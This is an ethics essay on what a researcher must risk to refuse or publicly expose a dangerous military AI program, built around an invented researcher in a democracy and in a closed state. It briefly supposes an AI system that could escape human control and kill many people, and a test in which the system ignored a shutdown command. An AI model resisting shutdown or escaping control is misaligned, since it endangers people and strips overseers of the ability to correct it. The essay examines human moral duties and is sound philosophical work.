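# How much a researcher must risk to refuse or expose a dangerous national AI program

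## What does it mean to refuse, and what can refusal cost?

Scientists have sometimes concluded that their weapons or intelligence work for a state was too dangerous to continue. Some refused to go on, and a few told outsiders. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same choice. Refusal means declining to start or continue work that one judges seriously wrong, and it includes resigning. Exposure means passing information about a program to overseers, the press or the public, with or without permission. Either can seriously harm the person who does it, and moral philosophers disagree about how much harm she has to accept.

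Judit, an invented researcher, trains large AI models and is good at it. She has a partner, a young son, and a father who lives on the money she sends him. Her managers ask her to join a classified project that will give an AI system wide control over military networks. After reading the plans, she thinks the system could escape human control and kill a very large number of people.

Suppose Judit faces the same project, and has the same opinion of it, in two different countries. The first is a liberal democracy, where she works for a private company with a defence contract. She can refuse, hire a lawyer, change employers or move abroad, and if the government charges her with a crime, it has to prove the charge before an independent court. The second is a closed state, meaning one that can stop researchers from leaving and can punish open refusal without independent courts. There, a ministry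 assigns her to the project, and the security service holds her passport and knows where her father lives.

### What a national AI program looks like in 2026

Work on such a program can happen at private companies as well as in government laboratories. On 1 May 2026 the US War Department, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced agreements to put AI from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that Oracle joined a few hours after the other seven. The department wants this AI to combine data and help its forces make decisions, and its stated larger aim is an "AI-first fighting force". More than 1.3 million of its personnel had already used GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, within five months.

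Many of the people who contribute to this program therefore work for private firms, as Judit does in the democracy. Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes how close the firms and the Pentagon have become, based on records that the news site The Intercept sued to obtain. Outsiders know only some of the terms. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites one press report that Google's agreement allows use for any lawful government purpose, and another that it limits domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

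The department also expects to change suppliers. It wants an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", and it signed the May agreements after a deal with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, fell through, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that by September the department was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's systems. A program that can replace a whole company can probably replace one researcher, and Judit has to consider that when she asks what her refusal would achieve.

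### Six options and what they cost

The table lists Judit's six main options, roughly in order of how much each exposes her to retaliation, starting with the least. She risks four kinds of loss: income and career, prosecution, prison or violence, and harm to her family. Prosecution is separate from prison because even a case that ends in acquittal can take years and use up her savings.

| What Judit does | Usual cost in a liberal democracy | Usual cost in a closed state |
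|---|---|---|
| Declines the post | A lost promotion or bonus | A blocked career and official suspicion; sometimes prison |
| Resigns silently | Salary and unvested shares, until she finds other work | Often impossible; the attempt may count as disloyalty |
| Resigns publicly | The same, plus employers who no longer want her | Prison or violence, and pressure on her family |
| Stays and does little | Poor appraisals, then dismissal | Nothing if nobody notices; a charge of sabotage if somebody does |
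| Reports to an overseer | Isolation, a lost clearance or a lost job, even where the law protects her | Prison, if the overseer answers to the people she reports |
| Discloses publicly | Dismissal, prosecution and possibly prison | Long imprisonment or death, with reprisals against her family |

In the democracy, a researcher who refuses mostly risks her money and career, and she risks prosecution mainly if she passes on secrets. In the closed state, even the mildest option can bring all four kinds of loss.

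Declining the post hardly counts as disobedience in a democracy. The philosopher John Rawls defined conscientious refusal as "noncompliance with a more or less direct legal injunction or administrative order". The reference entry *Conscientious refusal* (2015) contrasts this with civil disobedience, which is public lawbreaking meant to change a law or policy. Judit's managers have made her an offer, so she breaks no order by turning it down. In the closed state, the ministry has given her an order, so even a polite refusal is defiance.

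Whether a researcher resigns silently or publicly matters more than it may seem. Resigning publicly means giving her reasons, as a Google DeepMind engineer did in October 2026, according to Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). Resigning this way has badly hurt the careers of senior US officials. JURIST's *Muslim Ban or Otherwise* (2017) takes from a 1975 study by Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck the lesson that anyone who hopes to work at a high level in Washington again should not resign in protest. Even so, Clark's *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (2022) counts more than a hundred federal officials who resigned on principle under the first Trump administration. A machine-learning researcher may recover faster than a diplomat because she has more employers to choose from, although eight of the most likely ones now share a customer.

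Partial non-cooperation means staying in a program while working slowly, narrowly or on harmless parts of it. The table ranks it as riskier than public resignation because it depends on concealment, while a researcher who has resigned and said why has little left for her employer to discover. It resembles what philosophers call conscientious evasion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* illustrates with a conscript who covertly dodges the draft instead of openly refusing to serve and facing arrest. Marginal Revolution's *Should You Resign?* (2026), written about US officials, makes a respectable argument that staying preserves the power to slow, document and escalate, but warns that small compromises wear down the will to object. The table's ranking fits the democracy better than the closed state, where partial non-cooperation may even be the safest of the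 six options because all the others reveal what the researcher thinks.

Reporting and disclosing are forms of exposure, and Judit can do either without refusing anything. She could send a memo to an inspector one day and train the model the next. She could also resign and stay silent. Theorists have trouble placing exposure among the older forms of dissent. *Charting Dissent* argues that whistleblowing is neither conscientious objection nor civil disobedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists leaks and government whistleblowing as examples of "uncivil" disobedience, which may be covert or evasive. It also reports the view that Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance were civil, because he later took public responsibility for them. Whatever the label, exposure needs its own defence, because refusal withdraws only Judit's labour, while exposure releases information that she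 has usually promised to keep secret.

### Duties, permissions and excuses

An act is obligatory if it would be wrong not to do it, and permitted if doing it would not be wrong. A supererogatory act is morally good but goes beyond duty. J. O. Urmson revived this idea in 1958 with examples such as the soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002). In the democracy, if Judit's manager tells her to delete a test in which the system ignored a shutdown command, she is obligated to refuse. She is permitted to leave for a dull job in insurance, even if she could have found an interesting one. Publishing the plans to avert the danger, knowing that she will spend ten years in prison for it, would plausibly be supererogatory.

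An act that would otherwise be a duty may stop being one if it would harm the person doing it too much. Rawls held that supererogatory acts would normally be required "were it not for the loss or risk involved for the agent himself". Judit probably must warn a parliamentary committee if she can do it in one afternoon with almost no loss or risk, but few people would insist on it if the warning would send her to a labour camp. Some philosophers reject supererogation. They think a person ought always to do the best act open to her, so once Judit's suffering has been counted equally with everyone else's, it gives her no further excuse. Seidman (2008) raises a different doubt in *Powell's Choice*. He asks whether Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, should have resigned rather than make the case for invading Iraq, and he defends public resignation as a rebellion against normal constraints,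 including duty and ethics.

A duty's demandingness is how much the person who must fulfil it has to give up. Many philosophers limit it with a personal prerogative, a moral permission to give one's own interests more weight than a stranger's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* describes Samuel Scheffler's version, in which a person might count her own good up to ten times as heavily as other people's. Judit could then decline a sacrifice unless the good it did others was more than ten times her own loss. The prerogative would let her keep her savings from many worthy causes, but it would protect her much less if her sacrifice alone could prevent a catastrophe.

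Much also depends on whether her duty is negative or positive. A negative duty is a duty not to do something, such as contribute to serious harm, while a positive duty is a duty to do something, such as prevent harm that others will cause. Not training the dangerous system falls under Judit's negative duty, whereas warning the public about a system her colleagues are training falls under a positive one, if she has such a duty. Many philosophers think that doing harm needs a much stronger justification than allowing it, which Warren Quinn explained by saying that people's rights against being harmed are harder to override. A person can also do harm by failing to act. An actor can spoil a play by not turning up, and if Judit's job is to halt test runs that go wrong, she arguably does harm if she watches one go wrong and does nothing.

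Judit may reply that the project will hire someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a case that Frances Howard-Snyder devised against this kind of reasoning. Franz, an SS officer, tortures a man to death. If Franz had stayed home with a sore throat, his friend Hans would have done it in the same way at the same time. Franz still killed the man, and Hans's readiness to do it doesn't make the killing any less wrong. Judit's position is somewhat different, since she would add one part to something that may never go wrong. Still, the fact that the project would replace her isn't enough to show that she does no harm.

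Negative duties are usually easy to keep because a person can keep them by doing nothing, but in the closed state the authorities punish a researcher for doing nothing. If she can stay out of prison only by building the system, a strict negative duty not to build it requires her to go to prison. Philosophers disagree about whether a loss that large can make it permissible to break the duty.

A justification makes an act right or permissible in the circumstances, while an excuse removes or reduces the blame for an act that was still wrong. Suppose the security service threatens to jail Judit's father unless she joins. If she gives in and works only on the project's payroll software, the threat plausibly justifies her choice, since she adds little to the danger. If she instead builds the component she fears most, it is more natural to say that she did wrong, but under pressure that hardly anyone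 could have withstood.

In *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*, Bruno (2022) doubts that whether an act is wrong can be neatly separated from whether the person who did it is to blame. In his example, gangsters threaten to beat up Dudley, a grocer, unless he fires Ralph, an excellent worker. The usual verdict is that firing Ralph is wrong but nobody should blame Dudley. Bruno then adds a second employee, Ollie, who is mediocre and comes from a well-off family. It seems permissible for Dudley to fire Ollie under the threat, though it would have been wrong without it. So duress, a threat of grave harm used to force someone to act, can change what a person may do as well as how harshly others should judge her.

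A defender of the usual view can answer that threats can justify some acts and excuse others, which Bruno illustrates with arbitrary numbers. Suppose the threat counts 30 in favour of giving in, the reasons against firing Ollie count 20, those against firing Ralph count 40, and duress excuses any shortfall of up to 15. Firing Ollie comes out at 30 − 20 = 10, so Dudley is justified. Firing Ralph comes out at 30 − 40 = −10, which is wrong but within the excused range. If the gangsters wanted Ralph dead, the shortfall would be far too large for a full excuse. For Judit, payroll work is something like firing Ollie, and work on the dangerous component is something like firing Ralph, unless the component is so dangerous that working on it is more like killing him. Bruno thinks this answer leaves only a narrow range of acts that are excused but not justified, and he is not sure that the range exists.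 Courts apply further tests, such as whether the threat was immediate and left no safe way out.

"She need not refuse" and "she should refuse but cannot be blamed" both spare Judit from blame, but they are different verdicts. The first means she does nothing wrong by joining, while the second means joining is wrong but it would be unfair to hold it against her. Only the first helps her while she is still deciding, because she wants to know what she may do, and knowing that people would forgive her does not settle that.

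The verdicts also differ in what other people may do. The legal encyclopedia entry *Excuse* gives the example of a prison escape. Guards have no right to resist a justified escape, but they may resist one that is merely excused, because it remains unlawful. By the same reasoning, a colleague who locks Judit out of the computers does not wrong her if she has only an excuse. The contrast is less sharp if joining is permissible only because she may give her own interests extra weight, since the people whom the project endangers have interests too and may still try to stop it. The verdicts also affect what she owes once the threat has passed. If joining was permissible, she may regret it but has no wrong of her own to make good, whereas if she was only excused, she does have a wrong to make good and might begin by telling an inspector exactly what she built.

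## How much must a researcher give up to avoid taking part?

A person who keeps a negative duty may have to give up whatever the harmful act would have gained or saved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples. Someone who can make money only by telling a lie has to go without the money, and someone who can stay alive only by killing an innocent person has to die.

### George and the weapons laboratory

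The best-known example of such a choice comes from Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism For and Against*. George has just earned a doctorate in chemistry but cannot find work, and poor health limits the jobs he can do. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research, though his wife sees nothing particularly wrong with it. If he declines, the job will go to a man without scruples who will push the research along faster.

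Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Williams thought they would tell George to take the job and would find the answer obvious, since his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. He used the case to attack an idea behind that answer, that a person is just as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does himself. Williams called this negative responsibility. If it were true, George would be responsible for the extra weapons work his more zealous rival would do if George refused the job. Williams replied that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does", and he connected this with integrity, the idea that a person's actions should come from his own deepest commitments. He thought it absurd to demand that George drop such a commitment because other people's plans meant that keeping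 it would produce less happiness overall.

Williams did not base his argument on how bad George would feel. George is distressed because he believes the work is wrong, and counting that distress as just another unpleasant experience would mean no longer taking his belief seriously. Williams also did not think that people should always refuse to do things they find morally repugnant. In a companion case, a captain will have twenty captives shot unless a traveller named Jim shoots one of them, in which case the other nineteen will go free. Williams supposed that the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, but wrong that George should take the job.

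Philosophers often cite George to show that utilitarianism is too demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this only partly captures his objection. People who complain that a theory demands too much usually want permission to decline, but George thinks that taking the job would be wrong for him or anyone else, so he is also complaining that utilitarianism permits too much. *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (2015) goes further and calls the costs to a person's welfare a distraction. On this account, if utilitarianism is too demanding, it is because it holds people responsible for too much.

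That fits George, because the job would give him more money and comfort, and he believes his duty is to refuse it. So the example gives a reason to think he should refuse, but it doesn't settle how poor or frightened he would have to be before he could justifiably accept, which is the question Judit most needs to answer.

### Can personal cost outweigh a duty not to harm?

A person can be required to give up more to avoid harming someone than to help someone. In Frances Kamm's example from *Action, Omission, and the Stringency of Duties* (1994), a driver who would run someone over on an easy road may have to take a very dangerous one instead, but she might not have to take the same dangerous road to rescue a dying stranger. The example doesn't show how much a person must risk to avoid harming someone, or whether there is any limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, intuitions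 are especially divided on this question, and philosophers have given three different answers.

Some think that a person's own losses always count, against duties not to harm as well as duties to help. Duties not to harm are heavier, so the losses outweigh them less often. The prospect of losing both legs might justify letting a stranger die but not killing one. The encyclopedia illustrates this with invented figures. Suppose that intentionally killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least 100 others, and that a person's permission to save her own life is as strong as a duty to save ten lives. Her survival can't justify a killing by itself, but it can lower the number of people the killing must save. A killing that would have to save 100 strangers need save only 90 people if she is one of them. One way to get this figure is to count the 90 lives, including hers, and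 then add ten for her permission to favour herself.

Others think that her losses never count against a duty such as the duty not to kill. They can agree that killing is justified if it saves at least 100 people, but they deny that it matters whether the killer is one of them. Saving 90 people would not be enough, even if she were among the 90.

Immanuel Kant held a stricter version. Van Ackeren and Sticker (2014), in *Kant and Moral Demandingness*, discuss his example of a man holding money for an owner who has died. The heirs are rich and wasteful and don't know the money exists, while the man is generous, badly in need and has a family to support. Kant admitted that giving the heirs the money would be like throwing it into the sea, yet he thought a child of eight or nine could see that keeping it was wrong. Van Ackeren and Sticker call this silencing. When the man's need conflicts with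 his duty, it gives him no reason at all to keep the money, rather than a reason that the duty outweighs. They accept that a person could therefore have to sacrifice everything, through no fault of her own, for little or no good to anyone. If contributing to the project breaks a duty of this kind, the threat of prison gives Judit no reason to join, even if the ministry would replace her immediately.

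Still others let personal losses count against some duties not to harm and not others. In one example, somebody has thrown a man off a cliff, and he will crush you unless you vaporise him with a ray gun. Many people think you may, although he has done nothing wrong. Some also think you may save yourself from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards a bystander, or by throwing a bomb that destroys it and kills him too. Many of the same people would forbid you to push him in front of it. The usual explanation is that pushing him uses his death as the means of your escape, whereas the bomb would work just as well if he survived. (The falling man fits this explanation badly, since you do aim at his death.)

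The distinction matters for weapons work because George would be helping to make poisons and diseases for use against people. If Judit's system escapes control, the deaths will serve nobody's purpose, so in this respect she is closer to the person with the bomb. Someone who accepts the distinction could count a threat to Judit's life in her favour without doing the same for a chemist designing a nerve agent.

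The difficulty is to explain why a loss should count in one place and not another. Shelly Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), raised it against Scheffler's prerogative. If M stands for the weight she may give her own interests, the prerogative lets a person do what suits her as long as

loss to others ≤ M × gain to herself.

Most people think they need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. The formula gives this result only if M is so large that M times the value of $10,000 to the payer is at least the value of a life. But with the same M, the formula also permits her to kill her rich uncle to inherit $10,000, because the amounts on both sides are the same and the formula does not distinguish causing a death from allowing one. A separate rule against harming would block this result, but Scheffler rejected such rules.

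Those who accept a rule against harming still have to explain why personal losses can't outweigh it when they can outweigh a duty to help. People who weigh such losses against every duty have no trouble, because they can say that a much stronger duty protects the uncle's life. The other two positions need further explanation, unless their defenders also deny that personal losses limit the duty to help.

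Kamm's work suggests an answer to Kagan. She proposes that, between two people, each is entitled to what they have independently of the other. If Judit does not rescue a stranger, he loses only what he would have had through her efforts, which belong to her. If she kills him, she takes a life that he had without her. It seems to follow that the cost to her can limit what he may claim from her, but cannot give her a claim on what belongs to him. This seems to be a real answer, though perhaps an incomplete one. It explains well why harming is harder to justify than failing to help, but explains less well why a person's own death should count for nothing against a small harm to someone else.

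### Conscripts in unjust wars

Conscripts are the closest parallel to researchers in a closed state. Their government orders them to contribute to something that may be gravely wrong and punishes them if they refuse. The just war theorist Michael Walzer argued that soldiers do no wrong merely by fighting in an unjust war. He thought that once the law requires them to fight, they effectively have no personal choice, so the war is not their crime.

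McMahan answered in *The Ethics of Killing in War* (2004) that pressures like these are "at best excuses" and do not make it permissible to fight. He made the argument through a comparison in *On the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2006). Suppose a gunman will kill you unless you fight a stranger to the death. The threat gives you no right to try to kill the stranger, just as needing an organ transplant would give you no right to kill him for his organ. The threat does excuse you to some degree, roughly in proportion to how bad the threatened harm is.

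McMahan makes an exception for Roman gladiators. If two opponents both refused to fight, both would usually die, and their fight affected hardly anyone else, so each was plausibly permitted to try to kill the other. Soldiers are rarely in that position. They serve a cause that has other victims, and armies have almost never killed most of those who refused to fight. McMahan concludes in *Collectivist Defenses of the Moral Equality of Combatants* that most people who fight in unjust wars act impermissibly, but most have excuses, which sometimes remove the blame entirely.

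Judit's managers in the democracy might appeal to her loyalty instead of threatening her. They could argue that a country needs armies and courts, which can't function if everyone follows private judgment. McMahan accepts that officials may sometimes have to enforce laws they think unjust, but not that a just legal system could make it permissible for them to execute someone they know to be innocent. He argues that when a valuable institution goes wrong, the people who run it and benefit from it should bear the burden instead of passing it on to outsiders. He also thinks that only legitimate institutions can create obligations to obey. So the argument from loyalty is strongest in the democracy, where Judit could refuse at the least risk, and gives her little or no reason to obey in the closed state.

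The parallel is imperfect because McMahan is mainly concerned with wars fought for an unjust cause. He suspects that soldiers have a different moral status if their war has a just cause but is wrong for another reason, such as doing too much damage. A national AI program may well have a legitimate aim, such as defending the country, and still be wrong because it is reckless, which is Judit's objection to her project. McMahan's case against the conscript therefore applies most strongly to a researcher whose program is meant for conquest or repression. It applies less directly to one whose government is taking an indefensible risk for a decent purpose, though in either case the people who would die have done nothing to lose their right to live.

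### When the contribution is research

A soldier may shoot somebody himself, whereas a researcher improves a training method and other people decide what to do with the model. Lichtenberg (2010), in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the “New Harms”*, examines harms of this type, such as climate change and sweatshop labour. In the traditional picture of harm, one person's act is enough to injure a victim close by, but these newer harms result from the combined acts of many people, none of which is enough by itself. Avoiding such harms can be as demanding as helping people, because almost everything a person buys or does contributes to them.

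Lichtenberg places George somewhere between the soldier and the shopper. His research would harm people only through the acts of others, but she guesses there would be only hundreds of these others, or at most a few thousand, whereas a shopper is one of millions. George is therefore more responsible than the shopper. Judit is in roughly his position, and if she is as good as her managers think, she probably has more influence than most of her colleagues.

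Distance by itself seems a poor reason to excuse Judit. As Lichtenberg observes, people tend to feel responsible for effects they can see nearby and to feel nothing about remote ones. Judit may tune a training run without unease because the victims are far away, so her lack of unease is very little evidence that she isn't helping to harm them.

Sharing the work makes a bigger difference, although it is hard to say how big. Suppose 2,000 people work on the project and it has one chance in a thousand of killing a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths. If Judit divides this equally among the staff, her share is half a death. If she counts only the difference she makes, and her replacement would be just as good, her share is zero. These figures are invented, but with any real estimate her share would still depend on how she counted it.

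Zero seems too low a share of the harm to assign to Judit. Howard-Snyder's example of the two SS officers counts against it, and Unruh, in a doctoral thesis on harm, argues that a person can harm others by causally contributing to their bad condition, even if her behaviour makes no difference to it. Lichtenberg also quotes Derek Parfit's advice to ask whether one's act belongs to a set of acts that will together harm people. By that test, Judit can't treat her work as harmless because it is small, but the test doesn't settle how much of the harm to count as hers. If every member of staff had to answer for all 1,000 deaths, the person who services the lifts would be as responsible as the chief scientist. It seems closest to the truth to assign each person something like a share, larger for people whose work matters more, but nobody has a reliable way to calculate it.

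Lichtenberg suggests that people should do their fair share of avoiding harm, which for a driver might mean cutting emissions to a level that would be sustainable if everyone did the same. The idea is less useful to Judit, because if the system ought not to exist, there is no safe amount of it for each researcher to build.

The harm is also only probable, whereas the victim of McMahan's gunman must kill or be killed. People often impose small risks of death on others for ordinary benefits. Someone who drives to work does so for a salary, and that salary seems to count for something in justifying the risk. But pedestrians also benefit from cars and know that the cars are there, while the people a classified project endangers may get nothing from it and have no chance to object. So a personal benefit can justify imposing some risk, but a risk as large and secret as the one Judit sees needs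 a much stronger justification than driving to work does.

### Losing a job and losing a life

Roughly, someone with Judit's influence in a country where she can find other work is never excused for taking part to keep her job, but may be excused for taking part to save her life. This rule fails in other cases, and it doesn't distinguish between being excused for taking part and being permitted to.

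If personal losses count at all, losing a job must count for something. Judit would be adding to a shared risk, not killing anyone intentionally, so suppose that saving 20 lives is enough to justify causing one death, a less strict standard than in the encyclopedia's example. Suppose again that her own life counts as ten. Avoiding her own death could then justify contributing up to half an expected death (10 ÷ 20), which is her equal share of the project's expected deaths. If losing her career is a fiftieth as bad for her as dying, it counts as 0.2 lives, and avoiding it could justify contributing only a hundredth of an expected death. Her share is larger than that, so she would have to give up the career. The lift mechanic, whose part might be a millionth of the whole, contributes a thousandth of an expected death and could keep his job.

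These numbers are unreliable, and small changes to them would reverse the result. With the encyclopedia's original threshold of 100, Judit could contribute at most a tenth of a death to save her own life, so she would have to die rather than join. The calculation also treats a small chance of killing someone as a fraction of a killing, which many philosophers would dispute. Still, it shows that anyone who lets personal losses count has to weigh them against the size of the contribution, and so can't hold that losing a job never matters or that a threat to life always settles the question.

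There is some reason to separate jobs from lives more sharply than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that larger losses deserve extra weight in proportion to their size. On this view, a person might be free to withhold a benefit to others up to five times as great as her own loss if that loss is a headache, but up to twenty or thirty times as great if she would lose her legs or her life. Some would add that nobody ever has to accept being tortured to death, even to save many lives. These claims are about helping others. If the claim about torture applied unchanged to harming them, a person could do anything to others to escape being tortured to death, which is very hard to believe.

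The harm of losing a job also varies widely. Judit in the democracy might move to an insurance company and earn less. George has few other prospects, and his children are already suffering. If any loss of work could make it permissible to take a small part in a dangerous program, it would be a loss like his. Williams described all these hardships and still thought George should refuse a scientist's post.

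People who think personal losses never count will say that the threat of losing a job or even a life cannot make it permissible to contribute to serious harm. They can still judge the two cases differently if they follow McMahan, who holds that a greater threat gives a stronger excuse. A researcher who builds the dangerous component to keep her salary then has a slight excuse, and one who builds it to stay alive has a strong one, although both act wrongly. On this point the popular rule is too harsh about jobs and possibly too generous about lives, if it means that a threat of death makes the work permissible.

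A researcher who has already taken part may also have to give up more. Kamm compares someone who has pushed a child under the water in a bath with someone who fails to lift out a child who has slipped. If the child can still be saved, Kamm thinks it would be right to make the first person, but not the second, bear a loss as great as the one the child faces. Barry and Øverland (2014), in *The Implications of Failing to Assist*, similarly take it as fairly uncontroversial that someone who has recklessly endangered a child must bear much more to save her than a bystander would. If Judit read the plans, ignored them and worked on the system for a year, she may therefore have to accept losses to undo her part that nobody could have asked of her before she joined. If she had no reason to suspect the danger, she did nothing reckless, but Lichtenberg thinks that even a person who causes harm by accident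 has an additional reason to put it right.

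## Is there also a duty to expose the program, at the same price?

Suppose Judit turns the project down, loses a promotion and goes back to her old work. She has met her negative duty, since she builds no part of the system. But the project continues without her, and she remembers the plans. If she now has a duty to tell somebody, it looks like a positive duty, which would normally require smaller sacrifices than a negative one.

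Exposure also does some harm. The Ethics Centre lists breaking a promise and being disloyal among the wrongs a whistleblower may commit, and adds that colleagues may lose their jobs.

### What a bystander owes

In *How Much for the Child?*, Barry and Øverland (2011) ask what a passer-by must give up to save a dying child he did not endanger and has no special tie to. They are responding to Peter Singer's argument that anyone who can prevent something bad "without sacrificing anything nearly as important" acts wrongly by not doing so. Singer's best-known example is a child drowning in a shallow pond. They reply that the example shows very little, because the rescuer loses only clean clothes and some time.

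Barry and Øverland test Singer's principle with a case that demands a larger sacrifice. A traveller reaches a deserted hospital where a surgeon can save a dying child only with a serum made from a human limb, and the traveller is the only possible donor. A limb matters much less than a life, so by the principle he would have to give it up. They expect few people to agree, though they think he probably would have to give up a finger. They conclude that a bystander ordinarily has to make only a moderate sacrifice, relative to what the other person stands to lose.

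Barry and Øverland apply the same limit to money. They think Bob may refuse to pay for a neighbour's child to have life-saving treatment if it would take most of his retirement savings. Yet most people think Bob must act in a case by Peter Unger, where he can save a child from a runaway trolley only by diverting the trolley into a Bugatti in which he has invested nearly all his savings. Barry and Øverland explain the difference by saying that Bob took an undue risk when he put his savings into something so easy to destroy. A researcher who keeps all her savings in her employer's shares might be in a similar position. The explanation is not entirely convincing, because Bob was imprudent mainly towards himself, and it is unclear why that should make him owe more to a stranger.

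Their point about compensation is more useful to Judit. In their example, Bob can save a child from an avalanche only by diverting it into his new house. They think he need not do so if he alone will bear the loss, but he may have to if others will repay him. They also think people who would not repay him should not judge him harshly for refusing. So a country that pays a whistleblower's legal fees and finds her other work can ask more of her than one that leaves her to manage alone. Even then, it cannot ask her to accept every loss, because nobody can properly compensate her for years in prison.

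Judit may point out that many of her colleagues also know about the danger. Barry and Øverland think each person must still make a moderate sacrifice when others fail to do their part, although the colleagues who stayed silent may then owe her compensation for part of what she lost.

By this standard, Judit has to spend an afternoon with an inspector even if it costs her a bonus, but she does not have to go to prison. Losing a career falls between these, and Barry and Øverland deny that there is an exact limit. Since they let Bob keep his retirement savings, they would probably let Judit stay silent to keep the only career open to her, but not merely to avoid a duller job.

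### De George's conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George drew up conditions for disclosing an employer's conduct, which TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* reproduces for engineering students. In his account, an employee may go public if:

- her organisation's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public;
- she has reported the threat to her immediate superior, made her objection clear, and concluded that the superior will do nothing effective;
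- she has exhausted the other internal procedures, or at least used as many as the danger to others and her own safety make reasonable.

She must go public if, in addition:

- she has, or can get, evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer;
- she has good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent the harm at reasonable cost, all things considered.

If Judit's managers threaten her for complaining, she may stop using internal procedures and go public sooner. But the same threat makes going public more dangerous for her, so it can also remove her duty to do it. CIO Wiki, an online reference work, likewise reports that De George makes the duty depend on how likely the disclosure is to succeed and how it would affect the whistleblower.

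The evidence condition is hard to meet for someone who has declined a classified post. Judit has read the plans but kept no copy, and an impartial observer might reasonably doubt her memory. De George's conditions would then permit her to speak but not oblige her to. Copying the plans might give her better evidence, but it could turn a lawful complaint into a serious crime.

### Davis and complicity

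De George's approach became the standard theory of whistleblowing. Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argued that it conflicts with what people know about actual whistleblowers. His main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer for the company that built the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets. Boisjoly opposed the January 1986 launch, in which the shuttle broke apart and all seven crew members died. He later testified before a presidential commission about the decision to launch.

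Davis called the first conflict the paradox of burden. The standard theory, as the business-ethics blog Ethics Sage summarises it, requires people to prevent serious harm when they can do so with little sacrifice. But whistleblowers usually sacrifice a great deal, so the theory would hardly ever oblige anyone to become one. The paradox of missing harm is that some whistleblowers have no serious harm left to prevent. The crew were already dead when Boisjoly testified, though he could still prevent a false record of why they died. The paradox of failure is that whistleblowers seldom stop what they complain about, so few have good reason to expect success.

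Davis proposed that the duty comes instead from complicity, a person's own part in the wrong. In his theory, someone must reveal what she has learned through her work if she belongs voluntarily to a legitimate organisation, the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing, and her work will contribute to that wrongdoing unless she speaks. She must believe, with good reason, that the last two conditions hold, and she must be right. She doesn't need to show that anybody will be hurt or that speaking will succeed, and the theory has no separate test of how much she would lose by speaking.

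If Judit declined before doing any work, she has contributed nothing to the project, so complicity gives her no duty to expose it. If she trained the system for a year and then resigned, her work is still part of it, so resigning is not enough. In the closed state, the ministry assigned her to the project and she could not leave. She was never a voluntary member, so Davis's conditions do not apply to her.

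It is less clear how speaking out ends her complicity. If she tells the newspapers and the government carries on, the system still runs on her training methods. Davis could say that she has at least stopped helping the project by staying silent. That seems true, but the duty is then partly to dissociate herself from the project, and it is hard to believe that anyone must lose a career for that alone.

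Kline's *On complicity theory* (2006) defends the older view, arguing that the three paradoxes rest on misunderstandings of it or on misreadings of model cases such as Challenger and the Ford Pinto, a car with a notoriously vulnerable fuel tank. Two of the paradoxes have fairly simple replies along these lines. Whistleblowers who suffer greatly may have done more than their duty, in which case their suffering is no evidence against the theory. A false record of the Challenger disaster could have endangered later crews, so Boisjoly did have a harm to prevent. The paradox of failure seems harder to answer, though a small chance of preventing a very large harm may be reason enough to try.

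Kline's main objection is that complicity does not explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers, even though disclosure can damage a company's reputation, put its employees out of work and lose its shareholders money. The public accepts those losses because it wants to know about dangers, and it has little interest in whether an engineer is complicit. This is a good objection to using complicity to explain whistleblower law, but a weaker one to using it to explain the engineer's own duty, since the public's reason for protecting her may differ from her reason for telling the truth.

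The two theories are also easier to combine than the dispute suggests. If the duty came only from complicity, Judit could decline the post, learn that the system was about to escape, and say nothing, even though one telephone call would prevent the escape. If it came only from preventing harm, the person who built the system would owe no more than a stranger who happened to read the plans. It seems better to say that everyone who knows of the danger owes a moderate sacrifice, and that people who contributed to it owe more.

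### Civil servants and other office-holders

Boot (2019), in *Obligatory Whistleblowing*, argues that civil servants have an obligation, based on complicity, to disclose government wrongdoing. This obligation need not be absolute, and the threat of prison might still override it. But a complicit civil servant who discloses a wrong is trying to stop taking part in it, which is closer to fulfilling a negative duty than to rescuing a stranger. Someone who accepts that negative duties can demand more than duties to rescue should therefore expect her to make more than a moderate sacrifice. Losing a promotion would not excuse her silence, and she might have to lose her job.

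How much this covers depends on what counts as contributing. A clerk in the agriculture ministry serves the same government as the designers of a military AI system, but calling the clerk complicit in their project would be odd. In the democracy, Judit works for a contractor and isn't a civil servant, yet her part in the project could be larger than that of any official who supervises it.

The political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola instead base the duty on holding an office. An institution gives its members powers for a purpose, and they owe one another an account of how they use those powers. When something goes wrong, reporting it is part of the job. An official can therefore have this duty even if she took no part in the wrongdoing.

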